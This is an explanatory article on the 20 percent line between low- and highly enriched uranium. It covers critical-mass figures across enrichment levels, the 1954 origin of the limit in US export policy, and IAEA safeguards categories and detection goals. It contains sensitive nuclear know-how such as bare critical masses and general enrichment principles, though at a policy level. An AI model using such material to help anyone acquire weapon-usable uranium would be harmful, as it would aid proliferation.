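# The 20 percent enrichment line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium

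## Uranium enrichment and what the 20 percent line says

Enriched uranium contains a higher proportion of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium does. Most power reactors run on weakly enriched uranium, while a uranium weapon needs a far more concentrated form. International rules class uranium enriched to below 20 percent as low-enriched uranium (LEU) and uranium at or above 20 percent as highly enriched uranium (HEU). Of the two, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear programmes, counts only HEU as directly usable in a nuclear explosive. In *On the origins and significance of the limit demarcating low-enriched uranium* (2016), the historian Andrew Brown and Alexander Glaser write that governments use the distinction widely in policy against the spread of nuclear weapons, and that it has featured prominently in the argument over Iran's nuclear programme.

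### Two isotopes and a chain reaction

Isotopes are versions of the same element with different numbers of neutrons. A uranium-235 nucleus has 92 protons and 143 neutrons, and a uranium-238 nucleus has three more neutrons. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235 and 99.3 percent uranium-238, with a negligible trace of a third isotope. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are almost identical chemically, but their nuclei behave very differently when a neutron hits them.

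In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), the physicist John Holdren explains how a nuclear chain reaction works. A free neutron readily splits a uranium-235 nucleus into two large fragments. This splitting, called fission, releases a great deal of energy and two or three new neutrons. If, on average, at least one of those neutrons splits another uranium-235 nucleus, the chain reaction sustains itself.

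In uranium-238 most of them go to waste. A slow neutron almost never splits a uranium-238 nucleus. A fast one sometimes does, but the nuclei capture too many neutrons without splitting for uranium-238 to sustain a chain reaction by itself. Physicists have a pair of words for the difference: uranium-235 is fissile, because neutrons of any speed can split it, while uranium-238 is merely fissionable. (The captured neutrons do have a use. They turn uranium-238 into plutonium, the other main weapon material, which has its own rules.)

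Uranium-238 absorbs neutrons that the chain reaction needs, so raising the share of uranium-235 makes the reaction easier to sustain. The share required depends largely on whether the neutrons are slowed down. Most reactors contain a material such as water or graphite that slows them, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily than fast ones. The Canadian-designed Candu reactor, which uses heavy water for this, runs on natural, unenriched uranium. A weapon has no such material and depends entirely on fast neutrons, so it needs a much higher concentration of uranium-235. Ordinary reactor fuel can therefore run a power station for years but cannot be used in a bomb without further enrichment.

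Whether uranium can sustain a chain reaction depends on its mass as well as its enrichment. Some neutrons always escape through the surface, and a small piece has a lot of surface for its size, so below a certain mass the reaction dies out. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, defines *critical mass* as the smallest mass of fissionable material that will support a self-sustaining chain reaction. Analysts compare enrichments by their bare critical mass, which is the mass of the smallest metal sphere that can sustain a chain reaction with nothing around it. Lower enrichment means a larger critical mass. *Uranium Enrichment* (2021), a fact sheet from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington policy group, gives this as the main reason power-reactor fuel poses no direct weapon threat. As enrichment falls, the uranium needed soon becomes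 too much for any weapon a state could deliver.

### How a plant enriches uranium

The isotopes share the same chemistry, so a plant has to separate them by weight, which differs by only about one percent. Today's plants turn the uranium into a gas and feed it into fast-spinning cylinders called centrifuges. The slightly heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, drift towards the wall, leaving the gas near the middle with a slightly higher share of uranium-235. Each pass changes very little, so the plant sends the enriched gas through one centrifuge after another until it reaches the level the customer ordered. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) describes this difficult and expensive work as the main barrier between natural uranium and weapon material.

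Enrichment removes uranium-238 without making any new uranium-235. According to *Uranium Enrichment*, an overview by the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, one tonne of natural uranium can yield 120 to 130 kilograms of power-reactor fuel, 26 kilograms of typical research-reactor fuel, or 5.6 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. These products are enriched to roughly 4, 20 and 90 percent respectively, so each contains about 5 kilograms of uranium-235, and they differ in how much uranium-238 remains. The original tonne held about 7 kilograms of uranium-235, and the other 2 stay in the depleted remainder.

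### The scale and its names

The US Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025) gives uses for most of the levels that come up in policy.

| Share of uranium-235 | Name | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.7 percent | Natural uranium | Candu fuel; raw material for enrichment plants |
| 3 to 5 percent | LEU | Nearly all commercial power reactors |
| 10 to just under 20 percent | LEU, upper part (HALEU) | Advanced reactors, mostly still in development |
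| 20 percent and above | HEU | Naval reactors, some research reactors, weapons |
| About 90 percent and above | HEU, weapon-grade | Weapons; fuel for some research reactors |

HALEU stands for high-assay low-enriched uranium, where "assay" means the share of uranium-235. The Department of Energy and the NRC's *Safety of New Fuels* start the range at 5 percent, while Holdren starts it at 10. The narrower range is more useful here, partly because the World Nuclear Association notes that operators can adapt existing transport casks for uranium enriched up to 10 percent, whereas anything above that needs stronger physical security and different licensing. Uranium enriched to between 5 and 10 percent is called LEU+, and developers intend it for existing reactors, which would then run longer between refuellings.

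Designers want HALEU because it allows smaller reactors that run longer on one load of fuel, but it is still scarce. In July 2026, the Department of Energy conditionally committed some to NASA for a nuclear-powered mission to Mars and to Radiant Industries for a small reactor for the US Air Force, according to World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026). HALEU legally counts as LEU, the same class as the fuel in an ordinary nuclear power station.

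*The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), by the independent experts of the International Panel on Fissile Materials, estimates that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium (HEU) at the start of 2025, not counting material that had already been in a reactor. About 1,100 tonnes of that is in weapons or available for them. The other 140 tonnes includes reserves for naval and research reactors and American material awaiting dilution. States without nuclear weapons hold an estimated 4 tonnes, about a third of one percent of the total. Those 4 tonnes, and another 3.8 that France has declared civilian, are the only HEU under international safeguards, the system of inspections and accounts that checks whether material stays in peaceful use. The 20 percent line therefore has little to do with most existing HEU and mainly affects what states without nuclear weapons may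 make, buy or keep.

The term "weapon-grade" is slightly misleading. It refers to the enrichment that weapon designers prefer, because a higher concentration means they need less material, rather than the minimum a weapon requires. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, anyone with enough HEU and enough expertise could potentially make a weapon from it, at any enrichment from 20 percent up. Weapon-grade uranium also has peaceful uses, and some research reactors use fuel enriched to 90 percent to make medical isotopes.

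### The line, exactly

The IAEA measures enrichment by weight. It defines LEU as enriched uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235, and HEU as enriched uranium with 20 percent or more. Reputable sources often get this boundary slightly wrong. The Department of Energy describes HEU as "more than 20 percent", and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation uses "above 20%", which leaves uranium at exactly 20 percent in neither category. The NRC's *Highly (or High-) enriched uranium* gives "at least 20 percent", in agreement with the IAEA. The discrepancy doesn't affect security, but knowing which category includes exactly 20 percent is useful because fuel makers work close to that limit. The top of the Department of Energy's HALEU range is 19.75 percent.

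The IAEA classes HEU, uranium enriched to 20 percent or more, as direct-use material, which means that someone could make a nuclear explosive from it without enriching it further or transmuting it into another element in a reactor. It classes LEU, along with natural and depleted uranium, as indirect-use material. The class also affects the "significant quantity" that inspectors use, which is the approximate amount of material from which the IAEA cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive, after allowing for processing losses. A significant quantity is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235 for HEU and 75 kilograms for uranium below 20 percent. A store containing 50 kilograms of uranium-235 therefore holds two-thirds of a significant quantity at 19.9 percent enrichment and two significant quantities at 20 percent, although the material is nearly the same.

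### Two questions about a stock of uranium

A line on the enrichment scale might help answer two questions about a stock of enriched uranium. One is whether a weapon-maker could use it as it is (present usability). The other is how far its holder is from material that a weapon-maker could use (remaining distance). These questions are easy to confuse because more enrichment makes the answer to both more worrying.

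Present usability depends only on the material, but the remaining distance to weapon-usable uranium also depends on who holds it. A batch at 19.5 percent is just as usable in a country with no enrichment plant as in one with thousands of centrifuges, yet the remaining distance is very long for the first country and may be quite short for the second. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that diluting HEU with natural uranium to the level of power-reactor fuel effectively removes the risk that terrorists could steal it and build a weapon, because thieves have no means of enriching it again. It also warns that operators of commercial plants built for LEU could reconfigure them to produce HEU. Present usability is therefore nearly all that matters when the concern is theft, but it may well matter less than remaining distance when the holder is a state with centrifuges.

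The 20 percent line was meant to identify uranium that could be used in a weapon as it was. The IAEA's definition of direct-use material reflects this purpose, since it covers only material that can be used in a nuclear explosive "without transmutation or further enrichment". According to the *Editors' Note* to a 2016 issue of *Science & Global Security*, which introduced Brown and Glaser's research, the criterion goes back to a 1954 memorandum inside the US Atomic Energy Commission. American officials wanted to export fuel for research reactors and were looking for material "not suitable for any practical weapon". It was sensible to judge the fuel as exported in 1954, because hardly any country could have enriched it further.

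Explanations for a general audience often justify the 20 percent line by the effort needed to reach it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives as its first reason that reaching 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the effort needed for weapon-grade uranium. The figure is sound. The early stages take the most work because there is much more uranium-238 to remove, as the nuclear security specialist Sébastien Philippe explains in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny*. This is a good reason to worry about how little work remains, but a weak reason for putting the line at 20 percent, because almost as much of the effort is over at 19 percent. A holder of LEU just under the line is hardly any further from a weapon than a holder of HEU just over it.

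The IAEA's "conversion time" comes closer to measuring how far a state is from a weapon. For each kind of material, the IAEA estimates how long a state would need to turn it into finished metal components, cautiously assuming that all the necessary facilities already exist and work. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for HEU metal, one to three weeks for HEU in pure compounds such as oxide that have not been irradiated in a reactor, and 3 to 12 months for uranium below 20 percent. But that last category includes everything from natural uranium to fuel at 19.9 percent, so the measure does not distinguish between materials in the range where a state's closeness to a weapon changes most.

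The 20 percent line is clearly a choice officials made about how to classify uranium. A smooth scale was also possible, and the IAEA uses one for a different purpose, to decide whether a site handles enough material to count as a nuclear facility. It measures the material in "effective kilograms". For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, this is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, written as a fraction. One kilogram at 19 percent is 0.036 effective kilograms, and one at 21 percent is 0.044, with no jump at 20 percent. The unit is used for accounting and doesn't measure usability or enrichment effort.

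Even uranium's usability in a weapon at its current enrichment is less clear-cut than the two classes suggest. Holdren says a uranium explosive becomes possible in theory at roughly 20 percent, but would be hardly practical there because it would need a very large mass of uranium. The Union of Concerned Scientists contends that HALEU, just below the line, is also usable in a weapon, though in larger quantities than weapon-grade uranium. Both judgements depend on how quickly the required mass grows as enrichment falls.

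## How critical mass rises as enrichment falls

As enrichment falls, the mass of uranium needed for a chain reaction grows much faster than dilution alone would explain. In *On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors*, Glaser (2006) calculated the bare critical mass of uranium metal at a range of enrichments by simulating the paths of neutrons through the metal. The table gives five of his results. The last column is the critical mass multiplied by the enrichment.

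| Enrichment | Bare critical mass | Uranium-235 in that mass |
|---|---|---|
| 93 percent | 53 kg | 50 kg |
| 45 percent | 185 kg | 83 kg |
| 30 percent | 367 kg | 110 kg |
| 19.75 percent | 782 kg | 154 kg |
| 15 percent | 1,351 kg | 203 kg |

These figures are for comparing materials, not for showing how much uranium a weapon contains, so they don't have to match the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kilograms.

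When enrichment falls from 93 percent, a typical weapon-grade figure, to 19.75 percent, the top of the LEU range in practice, the mass of a critical sphere of uranium rises nearly 15-fold, to 782 kilograms. Dilution alone accounts for a factor of 4.7, since a sphere with the same 50 kilograms of uranium-235 would weigh about 251 kilograms at the lower enrichment. The remaining factor of 3.1 arises because the diluted sphere needs more uranium-235 to be critical, 154 kilograms instead of 50.

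### Where the neutrons go

A neutron inside a bare sphere of uranium can split a nucleus, be captured without splitting one, or escape through the surface. Uranium-238 makes fission less likely because it spaces the uranium-235 nuclei further apart. A neutron then has to cross more metal to reach one, and a uranium-238 nucleus may capture it on the way.

Uranium-238 also slows neutrons down. Only neutrons above a certain energy can split it, and many start out above that threshold. When one of them bounces off a uranium-238 nucleus, it can lose much of its energy and drop below the threshold. For practical purposes, the neutron can then split only uranium-235, and uranium-238 captures slower neutrons more readily than very fast ones. The National Research Council's *Affordable Cleanup?* (1996), a study of how to dismantle American enrichment plants, treats uranium-238 as inert because of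 this threshold. That is a simplification, since fast neutrons do split some of it.

A larger sphere can offset some of this because a smaller share of its neutrons escapes, but it doesn't reduce capture, since the mixture of nuclei is the same at any size. As enrichment falls, capture removes a growing share of the neutrons, so fewer can escape if the chain reaction is to sustain itself, and the sphere has to be larger.

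### The floor near 5 percent

At low enough enrichment, capture removes so many neutrons that the reaction would die out even if none escaped. Engineers express this with a multiplication factor, *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. A chain reaction sustains itself when *k* is at least 1. No neutrons escape from an infinitely large sphere, so its *k* depends only on the enrichment. At some enrichment this *k* is exactly 1, and below that enrichment no mass of bare metal is critical.

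Forsberg, Hopper and colleagues put that floor at 5.4 percent in *Definition of Weapons-Usable Uranium-233* (1998), where they sought to extend the rules for enriched uranium to uranium-233. Glaser found no bare critical mass at 6 percent or below, while the National Research Council gives 5 percent. The differences probably come from rounding and slightly different nuclear data, and they matter little for policy.

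Fuel for ordinary power reactors, at 3 to 5 percent, is therefore at or below the floor. As bare metal, no amount of it would sustain a chain reaction, so the common explanation that a weapon would need too much of it understates the case. The fuel known as LEU+, at 5 to 10 percent, starts around the floor and extends above it. Even at 10 percent, Glaser lists the critical mass only as "very large".

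The floor applies to uranium without a material to slow its neutrons. Reactors can run below it because water or graphite slows the neutrons. For the same reason, cleaning crews have to guard against accidental chain reactions in uranium that could not sustain one as dry metal. The National Research Council warns that fine uranium oxide in water can start a chain reaction at an enrichment of only about 1 percent, though this takes a very large mass.

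### What 15-fold and threefold mean in practice

The 15-fold increase in total mass matters most to anyone who has to move the material. At 93 percent enrichment, the sphere is 17.5 centimetres across and weighs about as much as a slight adult. At 19.75 percent, it is 43 centimetres across and weighs more than three-quarters of a tonne. The larger sphere would still fit in the boot of a car, but it would probably be too heavy for the car, and nobody could lift it in without machinery. Glaser points out that with a small critical mass, someone has to make or divert less material, and the material is easier to transport and hide.

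A thief would also have trouble finding that much in one place. According to *On the origins and significance of the limit demarcating low-enriched uranium*, a typical early research reactor of the kind American companies exported had 20 to 30 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent in its core. A bare critical mass at 19.75 percent equals 26 to 39 of those cores. Reactor fuel also contains other materials, such as aluminium. These add weight, and a thief would have to separate the uranium from them.

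The rules for guarding nuclear material reflect this difference in steps. Forsberg and colleagues reproduce the IAEA's 1993 guidelines, which put 5 kilograms or more of uranium-235 in the strictest category if it is in uranium enriched to 20 percent or higher. Between 10 and 20 percent, no quantity reaches that category, and 10 kilograms or more falls in the second. Below 10 percent, everything is in the third category or lower. A store with 154 kilograms of uranium-235 at 19.75 percent enrichment contains a full bare critical mass but still falls in the second category. Presumably the IAEA expects the weight of the material to deter a thief.

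The threefold increase in uranium-235 is a better guide to supply than the increase in total weight, and it is much less reassuring. An enrichment plant gets about 5 kilograms of uranium-235 from each tonne of natural uranium, so the sphere at 93 percent takes about 10 tonnes of natural uranium and the sphere at 19.75 percent takes about 30. Most of the extra weight in the second sphere is uranium-238, which is abundant and cheap.

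The National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016) estimates that a 40-megawatt research reactor running on weapon-grade fuel needs about 30 kilograms of fresh uranium a year. Its operator would receive a critical mass, 53 kilograms, in less than two years. On 19.75 percent fuel with the same amount of uranium-235, the reactor would need about 141 kilograms of uranium a year, and its operator would receive a critical mass, 782 kilograms, in about five and a half years. The critical mass is about 15 times larger, but receiving it takes only about three times as long, because the reactor needs more uranium each year to get the same uranium-235. In practice the difference in time would be smaller still, since a reactor needs somewhat more uranium-235 to perform as well on the less enriched fuel.

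The protection from dilution therefore depends on the adversary. The relevant factor is close to 15 for a thief with a van, but closer to three for a government that buys fuel openly and stockpiles it, even assuming the government can't enrich the fuel any further.

### A curve without a step

The critical mass changes smoothly through 20 percent enrichment. Interpolating between Glaser's figures gives roughly 840 kilograms at 19 percent, 765 at 20 percent and 700 at 21 percent, a change of about 9 percent per percentage point on either side of 20. The curve steepens gradually toward the lowest enrichment at which a critical mass exists. Halving the enrichment from 90 to 45 percent multiplies the critical mass by about 3.3, and halving it from 30 to 15 percent multiplies it by about 3.7.

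The National Academies plotted the same data and saw "no sharp boundary" from which to set a threshold, but this isn't a separate check because they used Glaser's numbers. Forsberg and colleagues did an independent calculation eight years before Glaser published his. They got about 750 kilograms for 20 percent, within a few percent of the interpolated figure, and their curve is also smooth. They say that "technical and political judgements" produced the 20 percent line because there is no clear line in the physics of weapons.

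Their own task is a good illustration. Uranium-233 is an artificial isotope, made from thorium, that can also fuel a weapon. In 1998 the rules gave no credit for diluting it: uranium-233 mixed with a great deal of uranium-238 needed the same protection as the pure isotope. Forsberg and colleagues wanted a dividing line equivalent to the one for uranium-235. They had no way of deriving it from uranium-233 alone, so they took the 20 percent line as given and looked for the concentration of uranium-233 with the same critical mass. The answer was about 12 percent. When they compared spheres of equal mass instead, they got about 11.5 percent, and they settled on 12, which several countries were already using. For uranium containing both isotopes they proposed a single test:

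(weight of uranium-233 + 0.6 × weight of uranium-235) ÷ total weight of uranium < 0.12

Without uranium-233, this reduces to the familiar limit of less than 20 percent uranium-235. The calculation can extend a judgement from one isotope to another, but people first had to decide that about 750 kilograms was too much.

Other officials have drawn lines at other points on the curve. The US Department of Energy grades nuclear materials by how attractive they would be to a weapon-maker, and the National Academies note that its scale gives uranium below 50 percent enrichment a lower grade than uranium above it. The bare critical mass at 50 percent is about 155 kilograms, a fifth of what it is at 20 percent. The department also accepts the 20 percent line but uses the 50 percent line for a different purpose, and the curve is equally consistent with both.

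Other properties also get worse for a weapon-maker as enrichment falls. For example, uranium-238 gives off more stray neutrons than uranium-235, so diluted uranium has a higher neutron background, which makes it harder to use in a weapon. This strengthens the argument for a limit well below weapon-grade. But the background, like critical mass, rises gradually as the share of uranium-238 grows, so it does little to settle whether the limit should be 15, 20 or 25 percent.

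Glaser nevertheless concluded that the 20 percent limit is useful for research reactors, and he argued against the idea, then gaining support, of fuelling new ones at 20 to 50 percent. He considered plutonium production as well as critical mass. Fuel with more uranium-238 produces more plutonium, so lowering the enrichment reduces the risk from the uranium but increases the risk from plutonium. The combined risk is low somewhere around 20 percent. This supports a limit near 20 percent for research reactors, but not that exact figure.

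According to Forsberg and colleagues, the weapon designers who advised the IAEA on its definition judged the critical mass at 20 percent too large to be practical, whereas American officials in 1954 had treated 20 percent as a compromise between reactor performance and usability in a weapon. People who agree on how critical mass changes with enrichment can still disagree about what is practical, as Holdren and the Union of Concerned Scientists do over uranium close to the line.

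## How 20 percent was chosen and entered the rules

The 20 percent line began in 1954 as part of an American export rule. The rule also capped how much enriched uranium each foreign country could hold, but the cap lasted only about four years. Andrew Brown and Alexander Glaser traced this history in *On the origins and significance of the limit demarcating low-enriched uranium*, mainly from a declassified government memorandum.

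### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations General Assembly that the nuclear powers share uranium and nuclear technology for peaceful use. His programme, Atoms for Peace, reversed the policy of the Truman administration, which had tried to prolong the American monopoly on atomic weapons.

Brown and Glaser describe the programme as partly propaganda, meant to calm public fear of the atom at home and show a peaceful side of American nuclear policy abroad. Eisenhower also believed that the United States could give uranium away without hampering its own weapons programme, while equal gifts might slow the Soviet programme because the Soviet Union had less uranium to spare. The programme had commercial appeal too. A country that wanted nuclear power would start with a research reactor, a small reactor for experiments, training and making isotopes,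 and the company that sold it would be well placed to sell a power station later. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, objected in May 1954 that spreading power reactors would increase the supply of material for weapons.

That August, the National Security Council, which advises the president on defence and foreign policy, issued directive NSC 5431. It supported building research reactors abroad and supplying their fuel, provided that the fuel was "of less than weapons grade". Nobody had officially defined the term. Natural uranium clearly qualified, and the 93 percent enriched uranium used in the more advanced American research reactors clearly did not, but companies couldn't design reactors for export until someone set a limit between the two. Lawrence Hafstad, the director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), proposed one.

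### Hafstad's two-part rule

Hafstad made his proposal in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Research Reactors for Foreign Application*, a secret draft report to the agency's general manager. He first considered the strictest possible test, the enrichment below which no amount of uranium could explode. The estimate at the time was about 5 percent, close to the minimum in modern calculations. He then considered what enrichment would be too low for a practical weapon. Information from Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, indicated that uranium at 10 percent was "not suitable for any practical weapon" but gave no definite upper limit. For anything more enriched, Hafstad suggested controlling the amount.

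Under his rule, a country could have any quantity of uranium enriched up to 10 percent. Between 10 and 20 percent, the country's total holding had to stay under a cap, which fell as the enrichment rose and was about 31 kilograms of uranium at 20 percent.

The phrase "not suitable for any practical weapon" therefore applied to uranium at 10 percent, although people now associate it with the 20 percent line. For uranium at 20 percent, Hafstad relied on the country not having enough material. But he wrote that a country with its full allowance might in theory make a single weapon, though this would take "the utmost ingenuity".

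He could have avoided that risk by stopping at 10 percent. He went higher because a reactor on less enriched fuel needs more uranium-235 and has to run at higher power to give experimenters the same intensity of neutrons. Hafstad's staff estimated that a reactor on 20 percent fuel would need only 20 to 25 percent more uranium-235 than one on 93 percent fuel, with little extra cost. On 10 percent fuel, it might need two or three times as much uranium-235, and its power would have to rise by a similar factor. That would be expensive, especially in reactors built for intense neutron beams.

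The 20 percent figure thus came from reactor engineering at least as much as from weapons. It was roughly the lowest enrichment that customers could use without much penalty, and the cap was meant to address the remaining danger.

Hafstad compared three American designs with versions adapted to 20 percent fuel. The last column below gives the total uranium in each adapted core, calculated from its uranium-235 content.

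| Design | Uranium-235 in the core at 93 percent | Uranium-235 in the core at 20 percent | Total uranium at 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials Testing Reactor, 30 megawatts | 4.6 kg | 5.75 kg | about 29 kg |
| "Swimming pool" reactor | 2.4 kg | 3.0 kg | 15 kg |
| Heavy-water reactor (CP-5) | 1.15 kg | 1.4 kg | 7 kg |

Two swimming-pool reactors or four heavy-water reactors would fit under the 31-kilogram cap. A single Materials Testing Reactor would use almost all of it.

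Hafstad doesn't seem to have expected this to matter. He asked for an initial 100 kilograms of uranium-235 for the whole programme and thought it could supply three to fifty facilities, depending on their design. Many would be very small reactors or experimental assemblies that produced almost no power. He also thought most of the uranium could be supplied at 10 percent enrichment or less "if necessary", in which case the cap would rarely apply.

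In 1954, no American reactor ran on uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent. Replacing the 93 percent uranium in existing alloys with 20 percent uranium would have made the fuel elements five to ten times as bulky, so manufacturers had to pack more uranium into each one. According to Brown and Glaser, the physicist Alvin Weinberg told an international conference in August 1955 that the United States had already tested samples of the 20 percent fuel it would offer to foreign countries.

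The rule did not account for the danger of plutonium, which forms from some of the uranium-238 in 20 percent fuel. Hafstad's table listed the output of a Materials Testing Reactor on that fuel as 0.6 grams a day, far more than on weapon-grade fuel. It was reasonable to ignore this for one small reactor, which would have to run without a break for more than 35 years to make the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA now treats as a significant quantity.

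### How the cap disappeared

The surviving memorandum is only a draft, but the cap appeared in at least one early treaty. The *Agreement for co-operation concerning civil uses of atomic energy* between the United States and Israel, in the United Nations Treaty Series (1955), allowed Israel to lease up to 6 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to no more than 20 percent. At 20 percent, that comes to 30 kilograms of uranium, which is so close to Hafstad's 31 that the match is probably not a coincidence.

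The treaty limit was already looser than Hafstad's, though. He had wanted to limit everything a country held, whereas the treaty counted only uranium that the AEC had supplied. It also let Israel have as much extra fuel as the AEC thought the reactor needed to keep running while used fuel was cooling or in transit. Used fuel is intensely radioactive and has to cool before anyone can ship it, and a reactor that had to wait for each shipment would stand idle. Israel had to send the used fuel back, but the limit covered only the fuel in use, so the total in the country could be higher.

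Customers then chose the most enriched fuel they could get. In November 1956 the United States agreed to lease Japan about 10 kilograms of uranium enriched to 19.5 to 20 percent, according to the text in "The World and Japan" Database. The amount was well within the cap, but the enrichment was as close to the 20 percent limit as a manufacturer could reasonably make it, and Hafstad's idea of supplying mostly 10 percent fuel was fading.

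American companies were also selling larger reactors than he had expected, many of them based on the Materials Testing Reactor. Brown and Glaser give early examples in Brazil, Denmark and Germany. These reactors ran at about 5 megawatts, and a typical core held 20 to 30 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent. One such reactor could take up nearly all of a country's allowance at startup. After the first refuelling, the country would have spent fuel in storage as well as a full core, and would probably be over the cap. Germany and Japan, which were building more than one facility, would exceed it sooner.

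The U.S. government raised the cap, although it could have kept it by selling smaller reactors or 10 percent fuel. In 1958 it amended its agreement with Brazil to allow 15 kilograms of uranium-235 at 20 percent enrichment, up from 6. The new limit was equivalent to 75 kilograms of uranium, almost two and a half times what Hafstad had proposed. That year the United States also began exporting highly enriched uranium for research reactors, and the original cap lost its purpose. Hafstad's rule, applied to weapon-grade fuel, would have allowed each country too little to run any research reactor of a megawatt or more.

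By then the programme had far outgrown his 100 kilograms. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) reported that in February 1956 Eisenhower had approved 40,000 kilograms of nuclear material for reactors at home and abroad. Much of this was for power reactors, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a few dozen kilograms per country must have begun to seem too little to argue over. In a joint progress report (1957), the State Department and AEC counted 43 agreements with other countries and warned that the practical problems of enforcing their safeguards were still unsolved. The United States had not yet carried out any inspections under them.

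The enrichment limit may have outlived the quantity limit partly because it was easier to enforce. An exporter can check enrichment once, before the fuel leaves the plant. Enforcing a limit on a country's total holding requires a running account of its fresh fuel, the fuel in its reactors, its used fuel and anything it buys from other suppliers. No organisation was keeping such an account in the mid-1950s.

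The enrichment limit was also easier to repeat. Even the summary of the Atomic Energy Commission memorandum describes uranium at 20 percent or less as "not of weapons quality" and leaves out the mass limit, which appears only in the recommendations and the appendix. By 1957 officials were stating as policy that uranium for export was not of weapons quality because its enrichment was limited to 20 percent. Brown and Glaser conclude that the mass limit was "quickly abandoned and later forgotten".

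### A "fully adequate" barrier

For much of the next two decades, the United States supplied highly enriched fuel and the 20 percent limit mattered little for its exports. The limit became important again in the late 1970s, when governments began to worry about how much of this fuel was in civilian hands. The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a large study of how civil nuclear technology might contribute to the spread of weapons, reported in 1980. One of its working groups recommended reducing the enrichment of research-reactor fuel, preferably to 20 percent or less, a level it described as "internationally recognized to be a fully adequate isotopic barrier" to using the uranium in weapons. The barrier is the uranium-238 in the mixture, which a thief cannot remove chemically.

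The 1980 statement is much stronger than anything Hafstad wrote. He thought 20 percent uranium was safe only in small amounts, but the evaluation called it fully adequate without mentioning an amount. The sentence that Brown and Glaser quote relies on international recognition and gives no calculation. Forsberg and colleagues found that the evaluation provided no technical basis for the 12 percent line for uranium-233.

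Twenty percent probably looked safer in 1980 than in 1954 because the alternatives had changed. In 1954, when Hafstad was deciding how far above 10 percent the United States could go, the country had exported almost nothing. In 1980 the working group was dealing with reactors that already used weapon-grade fuel, and American exports of highly enriched uranium had reached almost 18 tonnes. Uranium at 20 percent was a great improvement on that fuel at any quantity.

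The weapon designers who advised the IAEA gave the stronger view some support. They didn't necessarily contradict Hafstad, because he was asking what an ingenious country might conceivably manage, while they were judging what it would make sense to build. Glaser made his case for a limit near 20 percent in 2006, after governments had used the line for decades.

### From export policy to inspection rules

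The IAEA's founding statute, approved in 1956, puts all enriched uranium in a single class, "special fissionable material", with no line at 20 percent. The agency later began distinguishing direct-use from indirect-use material in its working vocabulary. The first edition of its safeguards glossary, published in 1980, already classed uranium enriched to 20 percent or more as direct-use material (Edwin Lyman, physicist, quoted in George Moore, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, 2025).

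Brown and Glaser point out that this classification doesn't entirely fit the analysis that produced the number. Hafstad believed that a country with enough uranium enriched to 20 percent, or somewhat less, might be able to make a weapon without enriching it further. He dealt with that possibility by limiting the quantity, but the IAEA's definition includes no quantity limit.

The glossary has no legal force, and its foreword warns against using it to settle disputes over safeguards agreements. But the same 20 percent limit later became the definition of highly enriched uranium in a legal text, the model Additional Protocol that the IAEA adopted in 1997. The protocol is an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access in countries that accept it.

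The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used the same figure in a 1979 rule on guarding nuclear material. For uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent, the rule set the threshold for the middle security group at 10 kilograms of contained uranium-235, as the IAEA's guidelines did. *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* criticises both the American and international systems because HALEU never reaches the top group, no matter how much a site has.

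The 1979 rule used quantity only to decide how well a site had to guard its uranium. A single American site could hold ten kilograms or more of uranium-235 at just under 20 percent enrichment with middle-level security. Ten kilograms at that enrichment means about 50 kilograms of uranium, which is more than Hafstad would have let an entire country hold.

Like Hafstad, the security rules draw a line at 10 percent, which separates their middle group from the lowest, but the reasoning seems to be different. Forsberg and colleagues explain the line by the size of the enrichment plant needed to make weapon material. They write that many countries could build a relatively small plant to do this with uranium already at 10 to 20 percent, but that starting below 10 percent would take a plant that was very difficult to hide.

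### What changes at 20 percent

Enriching uranium past 20 percent doesn't automatically break any international rule. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, bars states without nuclear weapons from making or acquiring them. It also requires these states to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use, but it sets no maximum enrichment. A state can produce highly enriched uranium for a research reactor if it declares the material and lets the IAEA inspect it. The main effect of enriching past 20 percent is that inspectors monitor the material more closely.

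The significant quantity falls from 75 to 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235, so a smaller loss becomes a serious matter. The standard timetable for inspections also becomes much tighter. In the 2001 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA set three goals for how soon it should detect the sudden removal of a significant quantity:

| Material | Detection goal |
|---|---|
| Direct-use material that has not been in a reactor, such as fresh HEU fuel | One month |
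| Direct-use material that has been in a reactor | Three months |
| Indirect-use material, such as fresh LEU fuel | One year |

Fresh fuel at 19.75 percent therefore had a detection goal of one year, compared with one month for fresh fuel at 20 percent. LEU fuel moves to a shorter goal after use because it then contains plutonium, which is direct-use material even inside spent fuel.

The IAEA based these goals roughly on its estimates of conversion time. It estimates that converting HEU metal takes 7 to 10 days, well under the one-month goal, and that converting LEU takes 3 to 12 months, so the one-year goal matches only the slowest case. Inspections that met both goals could still fail to detect a fast-moving state's conversion until it was complete, so they would have to rely partly on the threat of discovery to deter states from trying.

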